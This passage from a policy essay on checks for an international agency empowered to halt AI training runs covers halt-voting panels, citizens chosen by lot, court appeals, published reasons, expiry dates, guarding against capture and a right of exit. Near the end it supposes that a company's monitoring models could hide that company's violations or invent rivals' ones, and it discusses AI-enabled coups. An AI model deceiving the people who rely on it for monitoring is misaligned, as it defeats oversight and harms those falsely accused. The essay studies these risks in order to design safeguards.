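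| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring more votes for a halt protects against abuse but makes it easier for companies to block a necessary one. One solution is to let any single panel stop a run for seven days but require two to agree to a longer halt. A captured panel could then waste at most a week of a company's time, if it could not repeat the halt without new evidence.

The calculation fails if one person can control all three panels. In March 2025, for example, President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had designed to be independent. Different governments should therefore appoint the first two panels, and no single government should be able to dismiss their members.

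The third panel could consist of citizens chosen by lot for short terms. Carvalho suggests choosing some legislators and minor officials this way, as ancient Athens did, because nobody can arrange in advance for their friends to be picked. If a fifth of those eligible would do whatever the president wanted, a panel of five would have a 5.8 percent chance of a loyal majority, and a panel of 15 would have a 0.4 percent chance. Carvalho acknowledges that members chosen by lot may lack expertise and do not answer to voters. They would also depend on the agency's permanent staff, who could steer them, so the panel should be able to call its own witnesses, including critics of the agency.

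Courts can reverse a halt that breaks the agency's rules. A company should be able to appeal within days, but the halt should usually continue until the judges decide, because a dangerous run might otherwise finish first. Secrecy can weaken this kind of review. The US court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents usually hears only the government's side, and it rejected 11 of about 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012, though it made the government change some others. Judges reviewing a halt should also hear from the company and from an independent expert who can see the secret evidence.

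Published reasons would help outsiders spot a selective halt. The agency would have to name the danger, the test that revealed it and any other developers whose models had the same result. If three companies crossed the same threshold and the agency stopped only two, everyone could ask why. But some reasons would reveal how to build a weapon or train a better model, and officials can exaggerate the risk of disclosure to hide a mistake, much as the Atomic Energy Commission hid its estimates of a reactor accident. The agency could publish a summary and give the full evidence to the court and all the member governments.

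Expiry dates keep a temporary halt from becoming permanent by default. Each halt could last 90 days unless two panels renewed it on new evidence, and the agency's powers could lapse after five years unless the members voted to continue them. But renewal can easily become routine. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force more than 45 years later. Companies may also wait for a halt to expire instead of fixing the problem.

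These rules would matter little if a member government could use advanced AI to take over the agency. Forethought therefore recommends that government AI not serve partisan interests, and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Developers could also train models to refuse orders that break the law. Such limits are hard to enforce against the government, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards. But it expects that some would need other people's consent to change, and that leaders may never consider seizing power if they see no clear opportunity.

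The agency should limit its own use of AI too. If it monitored data centres with one company's models, that company might be able to hide its own violations or invent violations by its rivals. The agency could instead buy monitoring systems from several suppliers and compare their results. People should also carry out each halt, even if a machine could do it faster, because an engineer at a data centre can refuse an obviously illegal order, as some South Korean commanders did.

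A right of exit would protect member states if the agency became oppressive. It would be the hardest safeguard to design, because the country with the most dangerous project would have the strongest reason to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members withdraw on three months' notice, which is about as long as some training runs take. An AGI treaty could require two years' notice, with inspections and halts continuing during that time, but a government determined to finish a training run might expel the inspectors. Once a country had left, the remaining members could stop selling it advanced chips, though this would have little effect if it made its own.
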